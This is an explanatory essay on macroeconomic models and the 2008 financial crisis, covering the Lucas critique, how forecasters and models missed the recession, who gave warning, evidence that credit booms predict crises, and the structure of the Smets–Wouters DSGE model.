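# Macroeconomic models, the 2008 financial crisis and the divergence of national economies after it

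## What macroeconomic models are and what happened after 2007

A macroeconomic model is a set of equations linking variables across a whole economy, such as household spending, business investment, prices, unemployment and the central bank's interest rate. Governments and central banks use these models to forecast, to explain past booms and slumps, and to compare policies. In the autumn of 2008 many of the largest banks in America and Europe came close to collapse, and a world recession followed. Most of the models had not predicted it.

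On 5 November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II opened a new building at the London School of Economics. Luis Garicano, a professor there, showed her a display about the credit crunch, a sharp reduction in lending that had begun the year before. Hello! (2008) reported that she asked him, "Why did nobody notice?", and he answered that at every stage "someone was relying on somebody else".

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, put the Queen's question to some thirty economists, officials and journalists the following June. Besley and Hennessy (2009) summarised the discussion in a letter to her, *The Global Financial Crisis*. They wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity, and they blamed a failure of "collective imagination". Their only remark about models was that the financial and economic models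 of the day were good at predicting small, short-term risks, but few could show what would happen once things went badly wrong. This is the most useful remark in the letter because it is possible to check how the models performed.

Checking a model is hard because people use models for several purposes. A finance ministry may want to know what unemployment will be next year (a forecast), why output fell last year (an explanation), or how much higher unemployment would go if taxes rose (a policy comparison). A model can be bad at one of these and good at another, just as an engineer who can't predict the next earthquake can still judge which of two buildings is more likely to survive it.

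Economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, made this defence soon after the crisis. *Macroeconomic Models, Forecasting, and Policymaking*, a 2011 commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, concedes that most models failed to predict the crisis but holds that they remain useful for comparing policies. It adds that perfect forecasts are out of reach because a published forecast changes people's behaviour. This second point does little to excuse the forecasters of 2007, since they did not predict a crash that people then averted. The first point is stronger, though economists have no equivalent of the shaking table on which engineers can test a model building.

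### Three families of model

Central banks in 2007 had three broad kinds of model to hand.

The oldest of these models were large sets of estimated equations. The Federal Reserve developed one in the late 1960s and began to forecast with it in 1970. It had about 60 equations for how people and firms behave, which its builders fitted to past data with some help from theory. Its successor from the 1990s, FRB/US, has more than 250. Larger models can include things that smaller ones leave out, such as car sales, but it is hard to trace why they produce a particular forecast.

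A vector autoregression, or VAR, uses almost no economic theory. Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, used one with three series: unemployment, inflation and the short-term interest rate. Each series has an equation that predicts its value this quarter from the recent values of all three, with coefficients estimated from the data. Stock and Watson judged VARs reliable for describing data and forecasting, but less useful for working out causes or analysing policy. Economists at the Cleveland Fed add that the forecasts tend to be accurate as long as the central bank does not change how it sets policy.

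The newest were dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. Households and firms in these models plan ahead (dynamic), random events disturb their plans (stochastic), and the modeller solves all markets together, so that prices and people's behaviour affect each other (general equilibrium). To get total consumption, the modeller writes down what a household wants and what it can afford, works out its best plan, and adds up across households, rather than fitting an equation to the total directly. These models are difficult to solve and so stay small, usually with fewer than a hundred variables. In 2006 Christopher Sims, the Princeton economist who had brought VARs into macroeconomics, considered them useful for telling stories but not yet able to replace the large models for forecasting.

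Many central banks began using modern macroeconomic models for policy only in the mid-2000s, a few years before the crisis, according to *Modern Macroeconomic Models as Tools for Economic Policy* (2010), a Minneapolis Fed essay by the bank's president, Narayana Kocherlakota. In the versions they adopted, prices adjust slowly.

### Why economists wanted DSGE models

The case for the new models came out of the 1970s, when rich countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. Economists had earlier noticed that years of high inflation tended to be years of low unemployment, a pattern known as the Phillips curve, and had built it into the large models. In those models, a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

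In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* why a pattern like this can break. When the price of a firm's product rises, the firm cannot tell at once whether customers want more of the product, in which case it should make more, or all prices are rising, in which case it has no reason to. It therefore relies on experience. If inflation has usually been low, it attributes much of the rise to higher demand for its product and increases production.

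Output therefore departs from its trend only when inflation surprises people:

output gap = *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If *k* is one half and inflation has averaged 2% for so long that everyone expects 2%, output will be 1% above trend in a year when inflation reaches 4%. An economist who plots past data will find that two extra points of inflation reliably came with 1% more output. But if the government acts on this finding and holds inflation at 4% permanently, firms will come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation will shrink to zero, and the extra output will disappear while the inflation remains. *k* can also change, because it depends on how erratic the general price level has been compared with the prices of individual goods. If policy makes inflation more erratic, firms learn to ignore price rises and *k* falls.

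The Lucas critique is that the numbers in a model of past behaviour reflect past policies, and a new policy can change them. Lucas calculated how large the resulting error could be for a tax credit on business investment. Earlier estimates had treated each credit as permanent, but governments usually mean such credits to be temporary, and firms hurry to buy while they last. With plausible figures for the cost of capital and wear and tear, a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one raises the capital stock that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the earlier method implied, or somewhat less after allowing for delays in adjusting.

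Lucas praised the short-run forecasts of the large models, but he attributed their success to the forecasters' adjustments rather than to the theory behind the models. When an equation had missed in the same direction for several quarters, the forecasters shifted its constant to make up the difference. A model corrected this way can forecast the next quarter well and still give worthless answers about a change of policy. Defenders of DSGE models would rely on this distinction between forecasting and policy comparison after 2008, but it began as an attack on the models that came before them.

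Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was criticising, tested whether shifts in behaviour of this kind explained the 1970s and mostly concluded that they did not. But academic economists accepted the logic of the critique and began building models from things they expected policy not to affect, such as people's preferences and the technology firms use.

DSGE models probably do not escape the critique. In the usual version, a fixed share of firms, picked at random, can change their prices each quarter. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), considers this assumption elegant but clearly unrealistic. If inflation rose from 2% to 20%, firms would surely change their prices more often, and the "fixed" share would shift much as the Phillips curve did.

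The critique also bears on the response to the 2008 crisis. Lucas thought economists could assess policies that follow a stable rule the public understands, but he was close to despairing of assessing novel, one-off measures. The bank rescues and stimulus packages of 2008 and 2009 were mostly of that kind.

DSGE models remained in use after the crisis. Blanchard (2018) called the existing ones flawed but argued for improving rather than discarding them. He proposed five classes of model for different purposes, one of them for forecasting. For *Convergence?*, Blanchard (2025) surveyed 50 prominent macroeconomists. Of the 27 who replied, 17 thought the field had largely converged on its methods and main mechanisms, and 17 thought it was heading in the right direction. He acknowledges that he polled only the mainstream. He also recalls that in the summer of 2008 he called the state of macroeconomics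 "good", when the profession had missed how complex and important the financial system was, and he stands by that judgment.

### Four terms

A *shock* is a change that enters a model from outside and that the model does not explain. If the equations imply that productivity will rise by 0.5% this quarter and productivity instead falls by 0.2%, the modeller records a productivity shock of minus 0.7 points. Because a modeller can call any surprise a shock, the word can make it too easy to claim an explanation. Kocherlakota thought the most troubling weakness of the models of his day was that "patently unrealistic shocks" drove them.

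A model's *steady state* is the growth path its economy returns to once shocks have faded. If that path rises by 2% a year and a recession has left output 4% below it, growth of about 3% a year for four years closes the gap. Forecasts made with such a model at the bottom of a slump therefore nearly always show a recovery.

The *fiscal multiplier* is the change in national output for each unit of change in government spending or taxes. If the government spends an extra €1 billion and output rises by €1.5 billion, the multiplier is 1.5. Spending cuts reduce output in the same way, which is why a dispute over whether the multiplier was nearer 0.5 or 1.5 mattered so much in Europe after 2010.

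Central banks fight recessions by cutting interest rates, but they cannot cut them far below zero, because people can hold cash instead. This limit is called the *zero lower bound*. If a recession requires a cut of five percentage points and the rate is 2%, the bank can cut by only about two points.

### From the housing crash to the euro crisis

American house prices roughly doubled between the late 1990s and 2006, helped by mortgages to people with poor credit records. They then fell by about a quarter by 2012. Banks had bundled the mortgages into securities and sold them around the world, so when borrowers stopped paying, nobody could be sure who would bear the losses. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three investment funds because it could not value what they held. Banks grew wary of lending to one another, and by the end of the year the United States was in recession.

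On 15 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The American government rescued the insurer AIG the next day, short-term lending seized up, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic put public money into their banks. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 5.25% in the summer of 2007 to almost zero by December 2008. World trade collapsed that winter. In 2009 world output shrank for the first time since the Second World War, and American unemployment reached 10% that October.

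The same month, a new Greek government announced that its budget deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported, and lenders demanded higher interest. Greece used the euro, so it had no currency of its own to devalue. In May 2010 it accepted loans from the other euro countries and the IMF, on condition that it cut spending and raise taxes. Ireland took similar loans in late 2010 and Portugal in 2011. The panic eased after July 2012, when Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro.

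### How far countries came apart

Europe's economies shrank almost together but recovered at different rates. *Austerity in the Aftermath of the Great Recession* (House, Proebsting and Tesar, 2015) compares output per head in 29 countries, including the United States. Europe as a whole fared much like America, but about a third of its countries were still below their 2008 level at the end of 2013. Greece fared worst and Poland best. World Bank figures for output per head, adjusted for inflation, show the scale of these differences. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, publishes them as *Constant GDP per capita for Greece* and companion series for Poland, Germany, Spain and Latvia.

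| Country | Change in 2009 | Change from 2009 to 2014 | 2014 compared with 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | +2.5% | +16% | +24% |
| Germany | −5.3% | +13% | +8% |
| Latvia | −14.6% | +19% | −1% |
| Spain | −4.6% | −4% | −9% |
| Greece | −4.4% | −22% | −25% |

By 2014 Greek output per head was 22% below its 2009 level and a quarter below its 2007 level. A separate series from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, in DBnomics' *Gross domestic product at market prices*, is within a percentage point of these figures. Polish output per head grew every year over the same period, most slowly in 2013, at 0.7%. In 2024 Greek output per head was still about 10% below its 2007 level.

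The first column shows that Greece lost less output per head than Germany in 2009. Latvia lost about three times as much as either, yet it had recovered nearly all of its loss by 2014. Among these five countries, the size of the initial loss is a poor guide to what happened next. The choice of base year affects the comparison. Latvia's output per head had grown by 27% in the two years to 2007, so a return to its 2007 level is a demanding standard of recovery. Greece's figures are poor whichever base year between 2005 and 2009 is used.

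The record raises three questions about the models. Did they, or the people who ran them, anticipate the crisis with the data available at the time? Can they explain it in hindsight without treating the collapse of lending as an outside shock? And can they explain why countries that entered the same recession within months of each other had fared so differently five years later?

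## The forecasts of 2007 to 2009 and the people who gave warning

The staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York missed the recession by a wide margin. In *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, Potter (2011) compared their forecasts with the outcomes. In October 2007 they expected the American economy to grow by 2.6% in 2008. On the figures available in 2011, it had shrunk by 3.3% between the last quarter of 2007 and the last quarter of 2008, so the forecast was 5.9 percentage points too high. Their April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 percentage points too low, a difference of more than six million unemployed people. Private forecasters did about as badly.

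The unemployment forecast error is a better measure than the 5.9-point growth error because unemployment figures hardly change after publication. Statisticians first estimated that growth in 2008 was only slightly below zero, then revised it down over the next three years, so part of the growth error comes from not forecasting those revisions.

### A six-standard-deviation miss

Potter compared these misses with the errors that public and private forecasters made between 1986 and 2006. On that record, unemployment should have come within 0.7 points of the April 2008 forecast 70% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, 70% of them lie within about 1.04 standard deviations of zero, so:

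standard deviation ≈ 0.7 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 0.67 points

size of the miss ≈ 4.4 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 6.5 standard deviations

Potter calls it a six-standard-deviation error. If forecast errors followed a bell curve, one that large in either direction would occur about once in 500 million forecasts, or once in more than 100 million years of quarterly forecasts.

This number is not credible, and Potter rejects it because he considers the bell curve an erroneous assumption. The standard deviation of 0.7 also came from the Great Moderation, an unusually quiet period with two short, mild recessions in two decades. If the true standard deviation was twice as large, a miss of six standard deviations becomes a miss of three, which a bell curve would produce about once in 370 forecasts. The estimated odds of a disaster therefore depend heavily on the assumed spread of errors, and a calm sample makes that spread look too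 small.

Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, measured how much the assumed size of economic shocks affected forecasts of the recession. They fitted a standard DSGE model to data from the end of 1984 to the end of 2007 and used it to forecast 2008 and 2009 twice, once with random shocks as large as in those calm years and once with only the size of the shocks changed, using data going back to 1954. The central forecast was far too optimistic both times. With the calm-year shocks, actual growth fell outside the 95% forecast range and stayed there for about a year. With the larger shocks, it stayed inside, at the very bottom of the range.

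Using a longer history therefore did not improve the central forecast, but the model no longer gave the recession a probability close to zero. That would have mattered to anyone deciding how much capital a bank needed to survive a bad year.

In April 2008 the New York staff thought a severe downturn more likely than private forecasters did, but until the autumn they put the probability of a recession as deep as the one under way at no more than 15%. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the bank, pointed out that American share prices had fallen about as far as share prices had in countries that suffered depressions. When the staff included the link between share prices and depressions in their calculation, the probability rose to about 50%.

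### Why the staff missed it

Potter blames complacency most, after twenty years in which keeping the economy stable had looked easy, and his explanation has little to do with equations. Staff economists who studied the rise in house prices found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, so they played down the risk of a large fall. Potter thinks they demanded far too much evidence. The staff also paid little attention to the new kinds of mortgage lending, partly because they assumed that markets were pricing the risks properly. They understood from the middle of 2007 that a financial crisis was possible, but took until 2008 to work out how it would affect the rest of the economy. Banks that lose money lend less, their customers spend less and default more, and the defaults add to the banks' losses.

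The staff also discounted a warning from the bond market. In 2006 and 2007 interest rates on long-term government bonds fell below short-term rates. In *Models only get you so far* (2019), Potter notes that this pattern had given only one false alarm about an American recession, in the mid-1960s. The staff spent much of those two years debating whether the signal had become less relevant. Financial firms that the bank surveyed in the second half of 2007 put the odds of a recession well below 50%, but one began that December.

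Potter adds that Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed during the crisis, and his deputy Donald Kohn later thought they had given too much weight to the predictions of FRB/US, the Fed's large estimated model. This raises the question of whether another kind of model would have helped them more.

### Six models on the data of the day

Wieland and Wolters (2010), in *The Diversity of Forecasts from Macroeconomic Models of the U.S. Economy*, ran six models through the recession quarter by quarter. One was a VAR of output growth, inflation and the interest rate. Three were small theoretical models that used the same three series. The other two were DSGE models of the size central banks use. One of these was fitted to seven series and the other, developed at the Fed, to eleven.

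Each quarter they re-estimated every model on the data available at the time, before later revisions, and forecast growth for that quarter and the next four. They then compared the results with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects projections from thirty to fifty forecasters.

In the third quarter of 2008, before Lehman Brothers failed, professional forecasters on average expected a weak fourth quarter and then a pickup. The models predicted no downturn. After Lehman failed, the forecasters cut their estimates drastically, though not by enough. The models, which had data only up to the previous quarter, failed to predict the collapse. Wieland and Wolters also started the models from the forecasters' estimate of the current quarter. The models then predicted a return to growth in the next quarter, but the economy kept shrinking fast.

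The models did much better in 2009. From the second quarter, several of them forecast the recovery close to both the professionals' forecasts and what happened. Three were already accurate in the first quarter when the professionals' estimate of the current quarter was added.

The table gives the typical size of the errors in forecasting growth from the end of 2007 to the third quarter of 2009, measured as root mean squared errors in percentage points at an annual rate. The model forecasts used no input from professional forecasters.

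| Forecast for | Seven-series DSGE | Fed's DSGE | VAR | Average of six models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same quarter | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| One quarter ahead | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Two quarters ahead | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Four quarters ahead | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.4 |

The professionals were much better at judging the current quarter because they could read the news and the monthly figures. Their advantage nearly disappeared in forecasts a year ahead, where everyone was wrong by more than five points. Year-ahead errors in the 2001 recession were a little over two points.

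In a summary for VoxEU, a website where economists explain their research, Wieland and Wolters conclude that there is no reason to single out DSGE models. They were answering the Nobel laureate Paul Krugman, who wanted to return to older Keynesian models for policy advice.

Wieland and Wolters are right about the forecasting accuracy of the models they tested. The DSGE models did no worse than the VAR, and the Fed's DSGE model was slightly more accurate than the professionals a year ahead. But none of the six models used data on lending, house prices or bank balance sheets, so the comparison cannot show whether leaving these out was the mistake. It also excluded the older models that Krugman favoured. Wieland and Wolters judge those by the professionals' forecasts, reasoning that many professionals probably use such models. And Krugman's complaint was largely about policy advice, which a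 comparison of forecasts does not test.

The success of 2009 is also somewhat weaker evidence of forecasting skill, because the steady state pulls the forecasts of such models towards a recovery, and a model that forecasts recovery throughout a recession will eventually be right. These models had already forecast a recovery at the end of 2008 that did not come.

### The twelve who saw it coming

*No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009) tried to separate real foresight from the habit of predicting a crash every year. Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, searched for people who had predicted the crisis and kept only those who met four conditions. They had to explain how they reached their conclusion. They had to explain how a fall in house prices would lead to a recession, not just predict the fall. The prediction had to be their own and on the public record. It also had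 to include some timing.

Twelve people passed, among them academics, investors, a newsletter writer and a graduate student. Some of their warnings look better than others.

| Who | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Baker, American economist | November 2006: housing will cause a recession in 2007, with output down 0.7% | Output grew by 2% in 2007; the recession began that December |
| Fred Harrison, British writer | 2005: house prices will turn at the end of 2007 or early in 2008, on an 18-year land cycle | British house prices began to fall in November 2007 |
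| Eric Janszen, American investor | December 2007: American shares will follow Japan's in 1990, which lost 40% in a year | The Dow Jones index lost 41% in a year |
| Jakob Madsen, economist in Denmark | 2003: the worst recession since the Second World War is coming | Denmark kept growing until 2007; output fell by 1.1% in 2008 |
| Kurt Richebächer, newsletter writer | 2001: the American housing bubble will burst and bring a deep recession | American house prices rose for about five more years |
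| Steve Keen, Australian economist | December 2006: debt will bring a recession to Australia, which may already be in one | Australia avoided a recession |

The best-developed warning came from Wynne Godley, a British economist at the Levy Economics Institute in New York State. His model tracks the payments between households, firms, banks and the government. Every payment comes from somewhere and goes somewhere, so the accounts must add up to zero, and a sector that spends more than it earns must borrow the difference.

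An economy that relies on borrowing can go into recession when new borrowing slows, even if no one pays back any debt. Suppose households earn 100 and borrow 8, so they spend 108. If they earn 100 again the next year but borrow only 4, they spend 104. Their debt is still rising, but their spending has fallen by nearly 4%, and the shops and firms they buy from have lost that income.

In 2000 Godley and his colleague Randall Wray argued that American growth had come to depend on household debt and could not last. In 2006 Godley and Gennaro Zezza wrote that falling house prices would slow the growth of that debt, and that even a small slowdown would bring a "sustained growth recession" before 2010, meaning a period in which the economy grows too slowly to keep unemployment from rising. In April 2007 Godley's team forecast that growth would slow almost to zero before the end of 2008, and that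 unemployment would rise significantly and not come back down. The Congressional Budget Office was projecting average growth of 2.85% from 2007 to 2010.

Godley correctly forecast a downturn, its cause and its approximate date. But his team expected a squeeze on households rather than a run on the banks, so their forecast was too mild, with growth returning to near 3% in 2009 or 2010. For comparison, Bezemer examines a commercial model of about 410 equations that American policymakers used. It had no financial sector, and as late as September 2007 the head of the firm that ran it put the chance of a recession below 50%.

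Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, worked more from judgment than from a formal model. In the summer of 2005 he predicted that house prices would fall by at least 30%, after inflation, within three years. In August 2006, weeks after prices had started to drop, he wrote that the housing slump was enough on its own to trigger a recession, and he cited the troubles of subprime lenders, who lent to people with poor credit records, as an early sign. That November he predicted that the damage would spread first to builders, then to carmakers and other manufacturers, and then to shops, as households with falling home values and rising mortgage payments cut their spending.

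House prices took longer to fall than Roubini had predicted, but the recession came much as he had described it. Potter, whose own staff's forecasts were worse, credits him with a far more accurate sense of how bad the downturn could get.

### Whether they were lucky

If enough people make forecasts, someone will always be right. Suppose 500 people publish opinions about the economy and, at any time, 3% of them are predicting a housing crash followed by a recession. When one comes, 15 people will appear to have foreseen it. In the professional survey, too, some forecasters came much closer than others. Among regular participants from 2007 to 2009, the typical error three quarters ahead ranged from 0.7 points for the best forecaster to 9.3 for the worst.

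Bezemer knew the main objection to his list was that the forecasters on it might just have been lucky. He replied that lucky guessers would have all sorts of reasons for their guesses, while his twelve shared a theory. They distinguished financial wealth from real assets and worried about the debt that had grown alongside financial wealth.

This reply works only if the guesses are independent. Richebächer and another of the twelve, the stockbroker Peter Schiff, followed the Austrian school of economics, which is suspicious of credit booms on principle. Godley, Keen and the American economist Michael Hudson all used accounting models in which debt harms the economy. People with these views are likely to warn about debt in most years, so they will all be right at the same time when a debt crisis arrives.

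A proper test would include everyone who reasoned this way, at every date, and count their failed predictions as well as their successful ones. Bezemer started with successful predictions, but some of those he included had failed. For example, he supported Keen's prediction with official forecasts from early 2009 that Australia's economy would shrink that year, but it grew.

Potter suggests judging a forecast afterwards by whether it came true by luck or through a mechanism the forecaster had described in advance. By that standard Godley and Roubini did best, since each described a chain of several steps and most of them followed, which is unlikely to happen by luck. Harrison's date was remarkably accurate, and in 1983 he had also forecast the recession of the early 1990s, but two correct forecasts are weak evidence for a fixed 18-year cycle.

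### Two warnings without a date

Bezemer counted only warnings that gave a date, which excluded some of the most careful ones. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the IMF, spoke at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, which that year celebrated the career of Fed chairman Alan Greenspan. Rajan told the audience that changes in finance might have made a "catastrophic meltdown" more likely, though the probability was still small (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*).

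He argued that the way fund managers were paid encouraged them to take risks. In the 1950s and 1960s bankers earned more or less fixed salaries and had little reason to gamble. Modern fund managers earn much more when they do well and lose only a little when they do badly, and their investors compare them with their rivals. This rewards risks that bring a steady income in most years and a disaster once in a while.

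Rajan gave the example of a manager who sells guarantees against a borrower defaulting. The manager collects premiums and the returns look excellent, but the risk stays hidden until the borrower defaults. AIG had sold similar guarantees before its rescue in 2008. Managers also copy one another, because they are less likely to lose their jobs if everyone else fails too. Low interest rates increase the temptation to chase higher returns. Banks, meanwhile, were selling their simpler loans, keeping the riskiest slices and relying on being able to trade in open markets at any time. Rajan doubted that banks could still steady the system in a panic.

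Kohn (2005), then a Fed governor, replied the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, arguing that the new instruments let banks spread their risks and so made the system sturdier. He pointed out that share prices had collapsed and defaults had jumped between 2001 and 2003 without cutting off the flow of credit, and that output and inflation had been much steadier for twenty years. He added that Japan, the rich country with the worst financial troubles, still relied on old-fashioned banks.

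Kohn's evidence was accurate, but it came from the same calm years that misled the forecasters. Rajan had already argued in his speech that a long quiet period shows little about rare risks, and that a fall in share prices may do far less harm than losses on credit. In the written version, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), he noted that every loss on a financial contract is somebody's gain only as long as losses can move smoothly through the system. If institutions can't sell what they hold, as many couldn't in the autumn of 2008, the damage reaches the rest of the economy.

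Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Swiss-based bank for central banks, had been making a related case for longer and supporting it with data. In *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (2002), Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe presented evidence that sustained, rapid growth in credit raises the chance of a financial crisis when asset prices are also rising steeply. They thought this could happen while inflation was low, a condition that reassured other central bankers. Later that year Borio and Lowe (2002) wrote that the timing of a crisis may be unpredictable but that economists should be able to detect the build-up. Borio and his colleague William White presented the case at Jackson Hole in 2003, two years before Rajan spoke there.

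### Lucas's argument that nobody can forecast a crash

Robert Lucas, whose critique helped create DSGE models, defended his profession in *The Economist* in August 2009. He wrote that economists would not have, "now or ever", models that forecast sudden falls in the value of financial assets.

If everyone trusts a formula predicting that a share now trading at 100 will be worth 80 next Friday, nobody will pay 100 for it today. Owners will try to sell at once, and the price will drop to about 80 immediately. The only falls still to come are therefore ones that nobody could reliably foresee. Lucas took this argument from the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all available information.

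Lucas also defended the reassuring simulations that the Fed governor Frederic Mishkin had presented in the summer of 2007, writing that they were forecasts of what would happen if there were no crisis. That is a fair description, but it means that a crisis could not prove the simulations wrong, and that they could not help anyone judge how likely a crisis was.

The argument about prices is strong, and it explains why nobody who gave warning should get much credit for naming a month. But it is narrower than Lucas needed. It applies to assets that people can quickly sell or bet against, and houses are slow and expensive to sell. It also concerns prices, not output or jobs. At the end of 2008 everyone could see that share prices had fallen, yet forecasters still badly underestimated the fall in output that followed. And the argument rules out a reliable forecast of a crash next week, but not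 the claim that a crash in the next few years has become much more likely than usual.

Researchers can test that last claim if they have enough crises to study, but post-war America had very few. Ng and Wright (2013) found that the 2007 to 2009 recession was unlike most of its post-war predecessors because financial trouble and the paying down of debt drove it, and that this helps explain why predictors that work well at some times do poorly at others. The evidence therefore had to come from longer histories and more countries.

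In a 2012 study, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor assembled figures on bank lending in 14 countries from 1870 to 2008. Lending growth over the previous five years was a good predictor of a financial crisis. When it was one standard deviation above normal, the chance of a crisis beginning in a given year rose by nearly three percentage points, from an average of about 4%.

Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Sørensen considered asset prices alongside debt growth in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), which covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They looked for three-year periods when business debt grew unusually fast relative to output while share prices rose steeply, or when household debt did so while house prices rose steeply. The probability that a crisis would begin within the next three years was about 40% after such a boom, compared with about 7% in normal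 times, when neither debt nor prices had risen so quickly.

The four economists knew about 2008 when they chose what to measure, but Borio and Lowe had proposed the same combination of credit and asset prices in 2002, four years before American house prices stopped rising. Borio (2009) went back to those indicators after the crash and described them as having given a fairly good sense of the imbalances as they built up. Borio and Lowe's proposal is better evidence of foresight than Bezemer's list, because it stated a rule that anyone could apply to any country, and other people could then count its false alarms.

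One more check follows from Lucas's logic. If investors understood that a credit boom made a crash more likely, they would pay less for bank shares, and those who still bought would earn higher returns on average to compensate for the risk. Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong tested this on 20 rich countries from 1920 to 2012 and found that after large expansions of credit, bank shares crashed more often but earned less on average. Investors had apparently not priced in a risk that was plainly visible in the lending figures.

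### A raised risk without a date

If a boom has a 40% chance of being followed by a crisis within three years, someone who predicted a crash after every boom would be wrong more often than right, and even the correct predictions could be three years early. The rule is therefore close to useless for predicting when a crisis will happen.

An estimate of the probability of a crisis helps in deciding how much to insure against one, even if it does not predict the month. Suppose a crisis costs a country 10% of one year's output. If its probability is 7% in normal times and 40% after a boom, the expected loss is 0.7% of output in normal times and 4% after a boom. If requiring banks to hold more capital would halve the probability, the requirement is worth up to 0.35% of output in normal times and up to 2% after a boom.

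The New York Fed's staff had asked whether houses were overvalued, found the evidence unconvincing and played down the danger. If they had asked instead whether household debt and house prices were both rising unusually fast, the figures they already had in 2005 would have shown that they were. Those figures would not have predicted that Lehman would fail in September 2008 or that output would shrink by 3.3%. Tightening lending rules in response would also have drawn objections, because most such booms are not followed by a crisis within three years.

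## The Smets–Wouters model, without and with a financial sector

The seven-series DSGE model that Wieland and Wolters ran through the recession is the most cited of its kind. *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (Smets and Wouters, 2007) fitted it to American data from 1966 to 2004. Frank Smets, of the European Central Bank, and Raf Wouters, of the National Bank of Belgium, had earlier developed a version for the euro area. In a test on data from 1990 to 2004, the model forecast about as well as a good VAR one quarter ahead and considerably better over horizons of up to three years. That was a strong result for a model built from theory, but the whole test period fell within the Great Moderation.

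### Households, firms and the central bank

In the model, a single household stands for the whole population. It chooses how much to spend, work and invest, and it plans over an endless future. With Smets and Wouters's estimates filled in, and leaving out a term for working hours, its best plan gives roughly this rule:

consumption now = 0.41 × consumption last quarter + 0.59 × consumption expected next quarter − 0.12 × (interest rate − expected inflation + risk premium)

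Each quantity is a deviation from its steady-state value. Consumption depends on its level last quarter because people get used to a standard of living, and on its level next quarter because they prefer steady spending. Next quarter's consumption depends in turn on the quarter after it, so spending today depends on the interest rates the household expects for years ahead. The risk premium is the gap between the central bank's interest rate and the return the household demands on its assets.

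Firms produce goods with labour and with capital that they rent from the household. New capital takes a quarter to come into use, and changing the pace of investment is costly, so a slump in investment builds up over several quarters.

In the model, about a third of firms can set the price they want in any quarter. The others adjust their old price by a fraction of past inflation. Wages work the same way, with about 30% free to change each quarter. When spending falls, most firms therefore keep their prices roughly where they were and cut production and working hours, which causes a recession.

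The central bank follows a rule:

interest rate = 0.81 × last quarter's rate + 0.19 × (2.04 × inflation + 0.08 × output gap) + 0.22 × change in the output gap

The output gap here is the difference between actual output and what the economy would produce if all prices and wages moved freely. If inflation rises by one point and stays there, the bank raises its rate by about 0.4 points in the first quarter and eventually by about two points. The rule allows the rate to go below zero.

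Seven shocks disturb this economy. *Persistence* is the share of a shock that carries over into the next quarter.

| Shock | What it changes | Estimated persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Output from the same capital and labour | 0.95 |
| Outside spending | Government spending and net exports | 0.97 |
| Investment | How much capital a given outlay produces | 0.71 |
| Risk premium | The return households demand above the central bank's rate | 0.22 |
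| Price mark-up | Prices relative to firms' costs | 0.89 |
| Wage mark-up | Wages relative to what workers would accept | 0.96 |
| Monetary policy | Departures from the central bank's rule | 0.15 |

The two mark-up shocks have an extra term that makes them fade faster at first.

Smets and Wouters chose seven shocks because they had seven series to explain: growth in output, consumption, investment and real wages, plus hours worked, inflation and the central bank's interest rate. With as many shocks as series, some combination of shocks will reproduce the past exactly, so an exact fit is not evidence for the model. The evidence has to come from whether the shocks look plausible and the forecasts are accurate.

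### How economists solve and fit it

The best plans of households and firms follow nonlinear equations that nobody can solve exactly in a model of this size. Modellers therefore find the steady state and linearise the equations, replacing each curve with its tangent line at that point.

The model's linear approximation is accurate near the steady state and less accurate further from it. Because the model is linear, a shock ten times as large has exactly ten times the effect, and there is no threshold beyond which lenders panic. Whelan (2016), in *The Smets-Wouters Model*, a set of lecture slides from University College Dublin, considers it very unlikely that linear models like this can capture the risk of rare disasters.

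The equations also contain people's expectations. The modeller assumes that these match the model's own forecasts, and a computer then finds the path on which everyone's plans fit together. McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, write the result as two equations, the *state-space form*:

*z*ₜ = *d* + *T* *z*ₜ₋₁ + *H* *e*ₜ

*x*ₜ = *Z* *z*ₜ

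- *z*ₜ is the list of all the model's variables in quarter *t*, including some that no statistician measures, such as the output gap.
- *d* is a list of constants.
- *T* is a table of numbers for how each variable last quarter affects each variable now.
- *e*ₜ is the list of new shocks, and *H* is a table of how strongly each shock moves each variable.
- *x*ₜ is the list of the seven published series, and *Z* is the table that picks them out of *z*ₜ.

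In the Smets–Wouters model, *T* and *H* are calculated from parameters with an economic meaning, such as the share of firms that can reset their prices, whereas in a VAR the data alone determine the numbers in *T*. McDonald and Shalizi count 59 of these parameters, 18 of which are determined by the others. Smets and Wouters fixed five in advance, including the rate at which capital wears out (2.5% a quarter), and estimated the remaining 36.

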